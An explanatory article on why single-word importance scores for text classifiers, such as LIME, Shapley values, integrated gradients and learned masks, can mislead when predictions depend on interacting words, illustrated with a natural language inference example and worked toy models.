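# Why importance scores for single words can mislead when a text classifier relies on several related words

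## An example, and what word scores are meant to explain

A text classifier assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text or a pair of texts. For example, it might label a film review "positive" or "negative". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at those numbers why a given text got its label. Researchers have therefore built methods that score each word of the input, meant to measure how much that word contributed to one prediction. Software usually colours the few words with the highest scores. This display is easy to read, but it can mislead when the prediction depends on several words together.

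Chen, Feng and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks*. A classifier receives two sentences, "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" and "a man playing banjo on the floor", and has to decide how the second relates to the first. It correctly answers "contradiction". When single words are ranked by their scores, the top four are "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a".

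Someone who asks why the classifier answered "contradiction" probably wants an explanation like "the man has a guitar in one sentence and a banjo in the other, and he can't be playing both." The ranking includes both instruments but doesn't show that they clash, and it connects "banjo" with "guitar" no more closely than with "a". It also includes "man" and "a", which is puzzling because both words occur in both sentences and neither seems to contradict anything.

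### The task and the classifier's output

The pair comes from a task called natural language inference. The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis, and the classifier chooses among three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction, and neutral (neither). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the standard collection of 570,152 such pairs, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed paid workers the caption of a photo without the photo, and each worker wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, the guitar caption is paired with "A man playing guitar on stage" as the entailment, "A man is performing for cash" as the neutral case,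 and the banjo sentence as the contradiction.

"Definitely false" only makes sense if both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same boat. To remove this ambiguity, their instructions tie both captions to one photo. The label can depend on this assumption, as Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*. One of their examples pairs a black race car starting up in front of a crowd with a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose "contradiction", though without the assumption of a shared scene the label would likely be "neutral". The guitar pair depends on the same assumption, because two different men can play two different instruments.

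The other common sentence-pair task is paraphrase identification, in which the classifier decides whether two texts mean the same thing. Chen, Feng and colleagues use the questions "why are vikings portrayed wearing horned helmets?" and "why did vikings have horns on their helmets?", which their classifier correctly labels as paraphrases. A person would again point to a relation as evidence, the match between "horned" and "horns". Two of the single-word methods they tried put a question mark among the top four words instead.

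This kind of classifier reads its input as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It computes an output score for every label and picks the label with the highest score. A standard formula turns the output scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Many explanation methods work with log odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the label being explained. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to log odds of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, and 0.99 to about 4.6. Log odds spread out probabilities that bunch up near 1. A word that raises a label's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.09, but it cuts the combined probability of all other labels from 0.10 to 0.01. The log odds rise by about 2.4, slightly more than they do between 0.5 and 0.9.

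A separate procedure computes these word scores after the classifier has been trained and has made a prediction. It works out how much each word mattered to that prediction, often by altering the input and recording how the output changes. The scores apply only to that one prediction, so a high score for "banjo" in this pair doesn't show how the classifier treats the word in general.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

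The complaint about the guitar ranking is hard to assess without separating the different ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that doing so is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. On this view, asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility.

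The guitar pair shows how a highlight can be plausible but wrong. A display that highlighted only "guitar" and "banjo" would satisfy most readers, even if the classifier had never compared the instruments. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, cite an earlier finding that a network which sees only the hypothesis picks the right label 67% of the time on this data, compared with about 33% for guessing among three equally common labels. Certain words help predict the label. "Nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, and "animal" and "outdoors" mostly in entailments. If the classifier had reached its answer from the banjo sentence alone, a highlight on "guitar" would be wrong, however plausible it looked. There is no evidence that it did so for this pair, but the label doesn't count against the possibility.

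A faithful score can also look silly to most readers. A classifier might raise its score for "contradiction" when the two occurrences of "man" match, because the match suggests that both sentences concern one person. A high score for "man" would then be faithful.

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output on other inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it with two tests. In the forward test, people study examples with the model's outputs and then predict its output on new texts. In the counterfactual test, they see an input with the model's output and predict what the model will do when the input changes. In both tests, people predict once without explanations and once with them, and the difference in accuracy shows how much the explanations help.

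A counterfactual test on the guitar pair might change "banjo" to "guitar", so that the hypothesis reads "a man playing guitar on the floor". Readers would then predict whether the classifier still answers "contradiction". Someone who concluded from the ranking that the answer depended on the instruments would say no, while someone who noticed that the man is on stage in one sentence and on the floor in the other would say yes. The top four words include neither "stage" nor "floor", and even a perfectly accurate score for "banjo" describes the word's role in the original pair, not what the classifier will do when both sentences mention a guitar. So a faithful ranking may do little to improve simulatability.

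Plausibility is not a safe substitute for simulatability. Hase and Bansal asked their participants to rate the explanations and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a link. Because tests with people are slow, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, replace the person with a second model. They train it to imitate the first model and measure how much its accuracy rises when it also receives the explanations. To justify the substitution, they cite earlier work in which results from this kind of test correlated with human judgements of usefulness. The measure is still indirect, because a network may extract information from a list of word scores that a person would miss.

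Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions. Yet every highlight misstates what the model did. Researchers still treat usefulness and faithfulness as separate qualities. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists faithfulness, plausibility and utility (help with a user's goal) as complementary dimensions of quality.

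### Three claims in one complaint

Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that the guitar ranking is an untrustworthy explanation because the correlations between its words are unclear and "man" and "a" are "intuitively" irrelevant to the prediction. Their objection makes three claims that each need a different kind of evidence: that the ranking omits the relation between words, that it ranks irrelevant words high, and that it gives the reader a wrong picture of the model.

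The omission follows from the format. Sun writes a word-score explanation as a list with one number for each token. The guitar pair has fifteen words, so if each is one token, the list has fifteen numbers. A relation between "guitar" and "banjo" would need its own number, but the list has none for any of the 105 pairs of words. Highlights chosen by people also leave out the relations between words. When Camburu and colleagues collected human explanations for the inference data, they had annotators highlight the essential words and then write a sentence using them. They checked that the sentence also contained other words, because a correct explanation has to state the link between the keywords. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) likewise treats highlighted words as part of an explanation of an inference, but not as an explanation by themselves.

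The format doesn't show how much is lost by leaving out the relation between the words. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that coloured-word displays assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they do not endorse. If "banjo" pushes this classifier towards "contradiction" only because "guitar" is also there, the assumption fails for this pair and the missing relation is the main thing to explain. If "banjo" pushes just as hard whatever the premise contains, the list leaves out very little, though that behaviour would be odd. Only experiments on the classifier can show which is the case.

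The claim about irrelevant words has less support than it first appears to. "Intuitively" marks a judgement of plausibility, not a test of whether the classifier's output depends on "man" or "a". The human annotations for this data were also set up in a way that disfavours such words. Camburu and colleagues encouraged their annotators to focus on the non-obvious elements and skip whatever the hypothesis repeats from the premise, which here covers "a", "man", "playing" and "on". For contradictions, they required at least one highlighted word in each sentence. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) uses these highlights to judge plausibility and reports that annotators marked 18% of words overall, which would come to about three words in a pair of this length. A method that highlights "man" will tend to do badly by that standard whether or not the classifier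 used the word.

People also disagree about which words are relevant. The data include three written explanations of the guitar pair. All three mention the stage and the floor, but only two mention the instruments. The third reads, in full, "The man can't play on stage if he is on the floor." All three also mention the man, but almost any sentence about this scene would.

The top four words, including the odd ones, also come from a single method, IMASK, which learns which individual words to keep and which to blank out. Chen, Feng and colleagues ran three other single-word methods on the same classifier and the same pair. LIME and IBA picked mainly words from the first sentence and missed "banjo" and "floor". L2X focused on the second sentence and missed "guitar". The paper's own method, which scores groups of words, has both instruments in its top four. Since the methods disagree this much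 about a single prediction, "man" and "a" may rank high because of the classifier or because of how IMASK computes its scores.

Only a study with people can show whether the ranking gives readers a wrong picture of the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues didn't run one. They evaluated their explanations with automatic measures, such as how far the predicted label's probability falls when the top-ranked words are deleted, and left whether users understand the explanations to future work with specialists in human-computer interaction. A reader who sees "banjo" and "guitar" on the list may notice without help that the words clash, in which case the omission does no harm. Another may decide that the classifier generally gives too much weight to the word "man". A tidier list of only the two instruments could mislead more people than this one if the prediction actually depended on "floor".

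## How importance scores for single words are computed

The single-word methods that Chen, Feng and colleagues ran on the guitar pair differed on which words mattered. One reason is that they compute different quantities, because they alter the text in different ways and combine the classifier's outputs with different formulas.

Below, f(S) is the classifier's output when the text keeps only the words in the set S. The output can be the label's probability, its log odds, or the raw score before conversion into a probability. A text of d words has 2ᵈ such sets, including the empty set and the set of all d words.

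A very small classifier makes it possible to check each method against an answer that is obvious in advance. Suppose a film review contains the words "moving", "slow" and "the", and the output for the label "positive" is

output = 0.5 + 3 (moving) − 1 (slow) + 0 (the)

where each bracket is 1 if the word is in the text and 0 if it isn't. This classifier is additive, in the sense that Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, give the term: every token has a weight, and the output is a constant plus the sum of the weights. It has eight possible outputs.

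| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| the | 0.5 |
| slow | −0.5 |
| slow, the | −0.5 |
| moving | 3.5 |
| moving, the | 3.5 |
| moving, slow | 2.5 |
| moving, slow, the | 2.5 |

Each word always contributes the same amount, so a sensible method should give "moving" a score of 3, "slow" a score of −1 and "the" a score of 0.

### Deletion

The simplest method takes out one word, runs the classifier again and records the change:

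deletion score of word i = f(all words) − f(all words except i)

A word's score is the output for the full text minus the output when only that word is removed. For "moving" this is 2.5 − (−0.5) = 3. For "slow" it is 2.5 − 3.5 = −1, which is negative because the output rises when "slow" is removed. For "the" it is 0. Computing the scores takes only one extra run per word, so fifteen for the guitar pair, but it leaves out every text in which two or more words are missing.

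The formula doesn't specify what the classifier receives in place of the missing word. Sun lists deleting, masking and replacing as options, and they can give different scores. For example, deleting "banjo" from "a man playing banjo on the floor" leaves "a man playing on the floor", which is good English but suggests a man playing with a child or a dog. Deletion also moves the later words forward one place. A mask symbol, which is a placeholder for a hidden word, keeps the other words in position, but the classifier's training for its task may have included few such symbols.

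A third option is to set the word's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent each token, to all zeros. The zero embedding usually belongs to no real word, so nobody knows in advance how it will affect the output. The last option is to have another model propose words that fit the gap, and to average the classifier's output over the proposals. This keeps the text natural, but the score then measures the effect of replacing the word with the proposed ones. If the proposals are mostly "guitar", the contradiction might largely disappear. If they are mostly "drums", the two sentences still clash and "banjo" might get a score near zero.

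In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort scoring methods by five implicit choices: what counts as a missing feature, what reference the method compares the input with, what path it follows between the two, which altered inputs it samples, and what rule it uses to pass credit back through a network. They say the treatment of missing features is often the choice that matters most for Shapley values, though deletion scores depend on it just as directly.

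### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many words at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside. It approximates the classifier near one text by a linear formula with one coefficient per word, and those coefficients are the word scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the steps in the standard software:

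1. List the d distinct words of the text.
2. Draw a number s between 1 and d at random, then remove s of the distinct words, also at random. Every copy of a chosen word goes.
3. Record the classifier's output for the shortened text.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times.
5. Give each shortened text a weight that falls as more words are missing.
6. Fit the linear formula to the recorded outputs.

In symbols, the fit chooses the constant b₀ and the coefficients b₁ to b_d that make this sum as small as possible:

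sum over shortened texts z of weight(z) × [f(z) − (b₀ + b₁z₁ + … + b_d z_d)]²

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is still in the text and 0 otherwise. The software also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which Mardaoui and Garreau show to be negligible for texts of ordinary length. At the default settings, a version of the text missing half its words gets a weight of about 0.5, and one missing all of them gets about 0.0003. The coefficient for "banjo" therefore measures how much higher the output tends to be when "banjo" is present, across many versions of the text with words removed, with versions that keep more words counting more.

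The guitar pair has fifteen words but only eleven distinct ones. If the software treats the pair as one text, step 2 removes "man" from both sentences at once, so LIME can't separate the effect of "man" in the premise, the effect of "man" in the hypothesis, and the effect of the match between them.

The weighting in step 5 depends on a width setting, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their experiments, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25. The random sampling also makes the coefficients vary, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking such uncertainty in LIME's scores. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows, but the number of samples their proof requires rises very steeply with the number of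 distinct words.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a more basic limit. If the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the shortened texts and showing that figure to the user. This would help readers of a word display, because the list of words looks just as tidy when the formula fits badly as when it fits well.

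The film review has only eight texts, so sampling is unnecessary. If all eight have the same weight, each word's coefficient is the average output of the four texts with the word minus the average output of the four without it. For "moving", these averages are 3 and 0, which gives a score of 3. For "slow", they are 1 and 2, which gives a score of −1. For "the", both are 1.5, which gives a score of 0.

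### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. For a text, the words are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. Imagine starting from the empty text and putting the words in one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of a word is the change in the output when that word goes in, averaged over all possible orders. As a formula,

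Shapley value of word i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where |S| is the number of words in S. The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order. For three words it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one word and 1/3 for the set of two. In the film review, "slow" lowers the output by 1 whichever words are already there, so its average is −1. By the same reasoning "moving" gets 3 and "the" gets 0.

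The deletion score is the term of this sum in which word i is added last. In a text of fifteen words, this term has a weight of 1/15, and the other 14/15 of the weight goes to terms in which word i is added while at least one other word is still missing.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the output that has four appealing mathematical properties. They add up to the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty one. Two words that are interchangeable in every set get equal values, a word that never changes the output gets 0, and the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. Sarpong and Commey point out that this uniqueness holds only for a given definition of f(S), including how to fill the gaps. They cite earlier work that lists four distinct "Shapley values" for explaining models, which disagree even on small examples.

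Exact calculation needs an output for every set. That is 32,768 outputs for the guitar pair, and Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Software therefore estimates the values. One way is to draw random orders and average the changes, which gives the right answer on average and becomes more precise with more draws. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, offer another. Their method, Kernel SHAP, fits the same kind of linear formula as LIME but gives a text with k of its d words kept the weight

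(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of d. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty text, which means that the formula has to match those two outputs exactly. With fifteen words, a text that keeps fourteen of them, or only one, has a weight of 1/15, while a text that keeps seven has about 1/26,000. Fitted to all possible sets, this formula returns the Shapley values themselves. LIME's weights are very different at the other end: they are close to zero for nearly empty texts. Its coefficients are therefore generally not Shapley values and need not add up to the change in the output.

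### Gradients

Methods in this family leave the words in place and use the slope of the output. The gradient of the output with respect to one number in a word's embedding tells how fast the output would change if that number changed slightly. A neural network can compute all these slopes in a single backward pass, so the method is cheap. The gradient-times-input score is

score of word i = sum of xᵢ × (slope of f with respect to xᵢ)

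where the sum runs over the numbers xᵢ in the word's embedding. It estimates how much of the output would be lost if the embedding shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same all the way.

The slope often changes with the input. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, where its slope is only 0.034. At x = 1, gradient times input gives the feature a score of 0.034, although removing the feature would reduce the output to 0. A classifier that gives its label a probability close to 1 can behave like this, because small changes to any one word barely move that probability.

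Integrated gradients is a method that averages the slope along a path to avoid this problem. It starts from a baseline, such as all embeddings set to zero, and moves in a straight line to the real embeddings:

score of word i = sum of (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × (average slope along the line)

In the example above, integrated gradients gives 0.993, the full change. Software usually approximates the average gradient using between 20 and 300 points on the line from the baseline to the text. For smooth functions, the scores of all words add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline. The drawback is that the scores depend on how the model responds to the points in between, which are blends of embeddings that correspond to no real words.

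In practice, the scores can also fail to add up to the change in output. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied the method to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly along the line, and slopes don't capture such jumps. With 200 points, the sum of the scores differed from the true change in output by a median of 47%. The median fell to 17% when Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed.

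*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, derived it from a list of formal requirements, and claimed that no other method meets them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that other researchers found counterexamples. They give four sets of requirements, each met only by integrated gradients within a class of methods. The 2017 paper also acknowledges that it doesn't address interactions between input features.

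Applying gradients to the film review requires letting each bracket take any value between 0 and 1. The baseline sets every bracket to 0. The slope for "moving" is 3 at every point, and its bracket goes from 0 to 1, so its score is 3 × 1 = 3. "Slow" scores −1 and "the" scores 0. Gradient times input gives the same scores here because the slopes never change.

### Learned masks

A learned mask gives each word a value between 0 (blanked out) and 1 (kept), and an optimisation procedure adjusts these values. The aim is usually to keep the label's output high with as few words as possible:

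choose the mask that maximises f(masked text) − λ × (sum of the mask values)

The number λ sets the penalty for keeping a word. Sarpong and Commey describe several versions for images, including one that searches for the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction and one that trains a second network to propose masks instantly. IMASK applies the idea to words. It put "man" and "a" among the top four words of the guitar pair. Information-bottleneck attribution (IBA) adds noise inside the network instead of blanking out words, and measures how much noise can be added to each part before the prediction gets worse.

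Unlike the other methods, masking looks for the smallest text that keeps the output high. In the film review, with any λ between 0 and 3, the best mask keeps "moving" and drops the other two words, so the scores are 1, 0 and 0. "Slow" and "the" both score 0, although "slow" lowers the output by 1 and "the" has no effect. The mask is correct, but nobody could recover the classifier from it.

### Attention and relevance propagation

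Most current language models contain attention weights, which control how much each token draws on every other token. These weights are easy to read and display. Sarpong and Commey summarise the main objection to using them as importance scores. Researchers have found quite different weights that lead to the same or nearly the same prediction, so the weights alone don't show which tokens mattered. Others defend attention as one plausible explanation of a prediction among several.

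Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the output and works backwards. Each layer divides the credit it receives among its inputs, using rules that keep the total constant, until the credit reaches the words. With one common rule, in a simple type of network without constant terms, the scores equal gradient times input. Under some other rules, a word that has no effect on the output can still get a nonzero score.

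### When the scores agree

Deletion, the equally weighted fit, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give scores of 3, −1 and 0 for the film review. Adding the scores of the kept words to 0.5 gives the correct output for all eight texts in the table. For example, keeping "moving" and "slow" gives 0.5 + 3 − 1 = 2.5.

In an additive classifier, a word changes the output by the same amount whichever other words are present. Each of these methods averages that change over some collection of texts, so the average is that same amount. Apart from the effect of its small penalty, LIME's uneven weighting of the shortened texts would not alter this, because the correct formula fits every one of them exactly. Mardaoui and Garreau prove the basic case, that if a model's output only indicates whether one word is present, LIME's coefficients approach 1 for that word and 0 for the rest.

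The methods need the same reference point. Lundberg and Lee show that if the reference is an average input and features are independent, a feature's score in a linear model is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If 10% of reviews contain "slow", the word's score becomes −1 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.9. The classifier is unchanged, but the review is now compared with an average input, where the value for "slow" is 0.1.

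Another classifier outputs 1 if all three words of a text are present and 0 otherwise. For the gradient methods, its output is the product of the three dials. The same methods give each word the following scores.

| Method | Film review (moving, slow, the) | All three words needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3, −1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Equally weighted linear fit | 3, −1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Shapley values | 3, −1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
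| Gradient times input | 3, −1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3, −1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Learned mask (small λ) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. A word's effect is now 1 when both other words are present and 0 when either is missing, so its average effect depends on which texts are averaged and how they are weighted. Deletion measures the effect only in the full text, where it is 1. The equally weighted fit averages over all four combinations of the other two words, and the effect is 1 in only one of them, which gives 1/4. The Shapley value gives that combination a weight of 1/3.

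The scores also no longer predict the outputs. The Shapley values for two of the words add up to 2/3, but the output for those two words is 0. The deletion scores add up to 3, though the output never exceeds 1. This matters because people naturally read a score as a prediction about removal. As Leemann and colleagues describe it, they expect that removing a word with a score of 3 will lower the output by 3. That reading is correct across all removals only if the classifier is additive. Leemann and colleagues prove that simple versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, cannot be additive except in trivial cases.

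A full list of word scores, together with the constant, therefore fully describes how removing words affects the output only if the classifier is additive. For the guitar pair, such a list would compress 32,768 possible outputs into sixteen numbers. If the classifier isn't additive, no sixteen numbers can reproduce all of those outputs, however carefully a method computes its scores. Scores for pairs and groups of words are meant to capture what is lost. A display of only the top few words loses information even when the classifier is additive, because it leaves out the constant, the smaller scores and often the signs.

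Additivity also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose the film classifier's outputs are log odds. With "slow" in the text, adding "moving" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.38 to 0.92, a gain of 0.55. Without "slow", it raises the probability from 0.62 to 0.97, a gain of only 0.35. The classifier is additive in log odds but not in probabilities, so the methods will give different scores when words are scored by probability, even for a model this simple.

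Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if the methods share the same underlying choices. Otherwise it may reflect only the difference in choices. Their example is a product of two features that both equal 1. Integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2 if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives them 0 and 1 if the baseline is (1, 0), because only the second feature then changes. Disagreement is also common in practice. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

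So the four methods can rank the guitar pair differently without three of them having failed. But they would agree if the classifier added up a fixed contribution from each word and every method measured that contribution correctly.

### When a language model writes the label

A dedicated classifier computes one output per label, so it is clear which output a word's score explains. Many people now get labels from a general language model instead, for example by asking it whether two sentences contradict each other. The model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the reply is "The answer is contradiction", the words "The answer is" help to predict "contradiction", as do the two sentences.

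Nguyen argues that importance scores for a model that generates text have no fixed meaning until somebody states the question, which takes five decisions: which number to explain, what to hold fixed, which part of the reply is the target, how the model generates text, and which tokens can receive a score. In one example, a model translates "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The model's own "Le chien est" gets most of the credit for "noir" if all earlier tokens can receive scores, but "black" gets most of it if only the prompt can. Both results are correct, but for different questions, and it is a mistake to read the first as evidence that the prompt didn't matter.

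Nguyen measured the effect with integrated gradients on one model's short answers to 120 factual questions. The model's earlier tokens received 29% of the total score and the question received 25%. Much of the rest went to formatting tokens that carry no content. When Nguyen held the model's earlier tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the top five prompt tokens changed. This problem should be smaller when a model outputs only a one-word label, and much larger when it writes out its reasoning before the label.

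Importance scores can also depend on which of the model's output numbers they explain. Nguyen scored the prompt tokens by their effect on the chosen token's raw score, log probability and probability, and the rank correlations between the resulting lists were only 0.47 to 0.62. These figures come from one method and one model, so they may not carry over to a classifier with three labels. The same choice arises with such a classifier, though, and coloured displays of the scores rarely show which number was used.

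## What it means for words to be correlated

Chen and colleagues object that the "correlations" between the words in the guitar ranking are unclear, but they don't define the term. Researchers use it for three things. The first is co-occurrence, the tendency of two words to appear in the same texts. The second is interaction, the part of the words' joint effect on a model's output that isn't the sum of their separate effects. The third is a relation of meaning that a reader notices, such as the clash between "guitar" and "banjo" or the match between "horned" and "horns". Counting words in texts reveals co-occurrence, but only running the model reveals interaction, and a reader can see a relation of meaning without doing either.

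### Co-occurrence

A common measure of co-occurrence is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For its use on words, researchers usually cite *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* by Church and Hanks (1990). It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

In a sample of 50 million words from Wikipedia, "puerto" occurs 1,938 times, "rico" 1,311 times and the pair 1,159 times. By chance, the pair would occur about 0.05 times. The actual count is about 22,800 times the count expected by chance, and the natural logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), is 10.0. "Of" and "and" are far more common and would occur together about 48,000 times by chance, but they do so only 1,190 times, so their PMI is −3.7. A PMI of 0 means that two words appear together as often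 as expected by chance.

How correlated two words appear depends on what counts as "together", which could be side by side, in the same text, or with one word in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. It also depends on the measure. PMI, for example, tends to favour rare words. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of finding pairs that belong together. Raw counts pick out "the United" and "the family", while the squared correlation coefficient picks out "ice hockey".

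Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, use "correlated" in this data sense. They score groups of correlated features, which users can supply or find by clustering the data. Their examples are duplicated sensors, which rise and fall together, and synonyms, which often don't because writers use one in place of another. A text that mentions a cemetery may never use "graveyard", even though both words tend to appear near "buried" and "funeral". So two words can be close in meaning because they share neighbours, but rarely appear together.

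### Interaction

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define feature interactions as "the contextual dependence between features that jointly impact predictions". Measuring the interaction between two words takes four runs of the model: with both words, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. The rest of the text stays the same. If v is the output, then

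interaction = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

The interaction between two words is the effect of adding the first when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. As Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, the result is 0 if the words don't interact, because adding the first word has the same effect either way. For "moving" and "slow" in the additive film classifier, the calculation is 2.5 − 3.5 − (−0.5) + 0.5 = 0. A positive interaction means that each word adds more to the output when the other is present, and a negative one means that it adds less.

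### Three models with the same Shapley values

Suppose a text has two words, and three models each output 4 when both words are present and 0 when neither is. The models differ only in what they output when just one of the words is present.

| | Both words needed | Each word adds 2 | Either word is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v(first) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| v(second) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
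| v(both) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Deletion scores | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Interaction | +4 | 0 | −4 |

Two words can be added in only two orders. If the model needs both words, the first one added contributes 0 and the second contributes 4. If either word is enough, the first contributes 4 and the second contributes 0. Each word averages 2 in both cases, the same as when each word always contributes 2.

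Three different ways of deciding can therefore produce the same Shapley values. When one word is removed, the output may fall to 0, fall to 2, or stay at 4, and a reader can't tell which from the values. Each word's Shapley value is its effect on its own plus half the interaction, and the total doesn't show how much comes from each.

A word's deletion score is its effect on its own plus the whole interaction. Deletion scores differ across these three models, but they add up to 8, 4 and 0 even though the output changes by 4 each time. When either word is enough, both score 0 and would come last in a ranking. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes a similar problem with scores for whole datasets, where an informative feature can get no credit because other features carry the same information.

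Dhamdhere and colleagues propose an index whose version for single words and pairs gives each word a score for its effect on its own and gives the pair a separate score for the interaction. The scores for the two words and the pair are then 0, 0 and +4 in the first model, 2, 2 and 0 in the second, and 4, 4 and −4 in the third. Each set adds up to 4, but no two sets are the same.

### Reading the sign

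An interaction can be negative even when the words aren't redundant, because one word may reverse the other's effect. Suppose "good" raises a review's output by 3, "not" alone does nothing, and "not good" lowers the output by 3. The interaction is −3 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −6. Conversely, redundant words that lower the output have a positive interaction. If either of two words lowers the output from 0 to −4, and both together lower it no further, the interaction is −4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = +4.

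Dhamdhere and colleagues found this pattern in a model of house prices. For houses with below-average predicted prices, features tended to have negative effects on their own and positive interactions with each other. They call such features "substitutes" and suggest that the model treats them this way because they are correlated in the data. But they use "complementarity" for an interaction in a film review that also has the opposite sign to the separate effects, so such labels are hard to interpret without the four outputs.

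In a longer text, the interaction between two words can also depend on the other words. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of three words are present and 0 otherwise. Without the third word, the output is 1 only if both of the others are present, so their interaction is +1. With the third word, either of the others is enough, so their interaction is −1.

A single number for the pair has to average these two results, and the available indices weight them differently. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the case without the third word a weight of 2/3, so the pair gets 1/3. The older Shapley interaction index weights both cases equally, so the pair gets 0 even though the model isn't additive. *Faith-Shap* (2022) sets out the formal requirements that separate these indices. One is that the scores add up to the total change in the output, which the older index doesn't guarantee.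 In a text of only two words, there is nothing to average, so the indices give the same interaction score.

### Words that co-occur without interacting

If a classifier adds 2 for "Puerto" and 2 for "Rico", their interaction is 0, however often they appear together. Interactions in real models don't closely follow co-occurrence either. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions in language models that predict a hidden or upcoming token. In BERT, tokens interacted more strongly than average when they belonged to the same multiword expression, such as the idiom "break a leg". In GPT-2, this held mainly for tokens further apart and further from the predicted one. But in XLM-RoBERTa, pieces of the same word interacted more weakly than neighbouring tokens in general, in English, German and Turkish.

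Singhvi and colleagues suggest that a missing piece of a word matters little because the model can infer it from the rest. This can't be the full explanation if the word's two pieces are each other's only clue. Removing either one would then change little, but removing both would change a lot. Their measure ignores sign, so it would score this negative interaction as strong. The weak interactions they found make more sense if the surrounding text can make up for the loss of both pieces.

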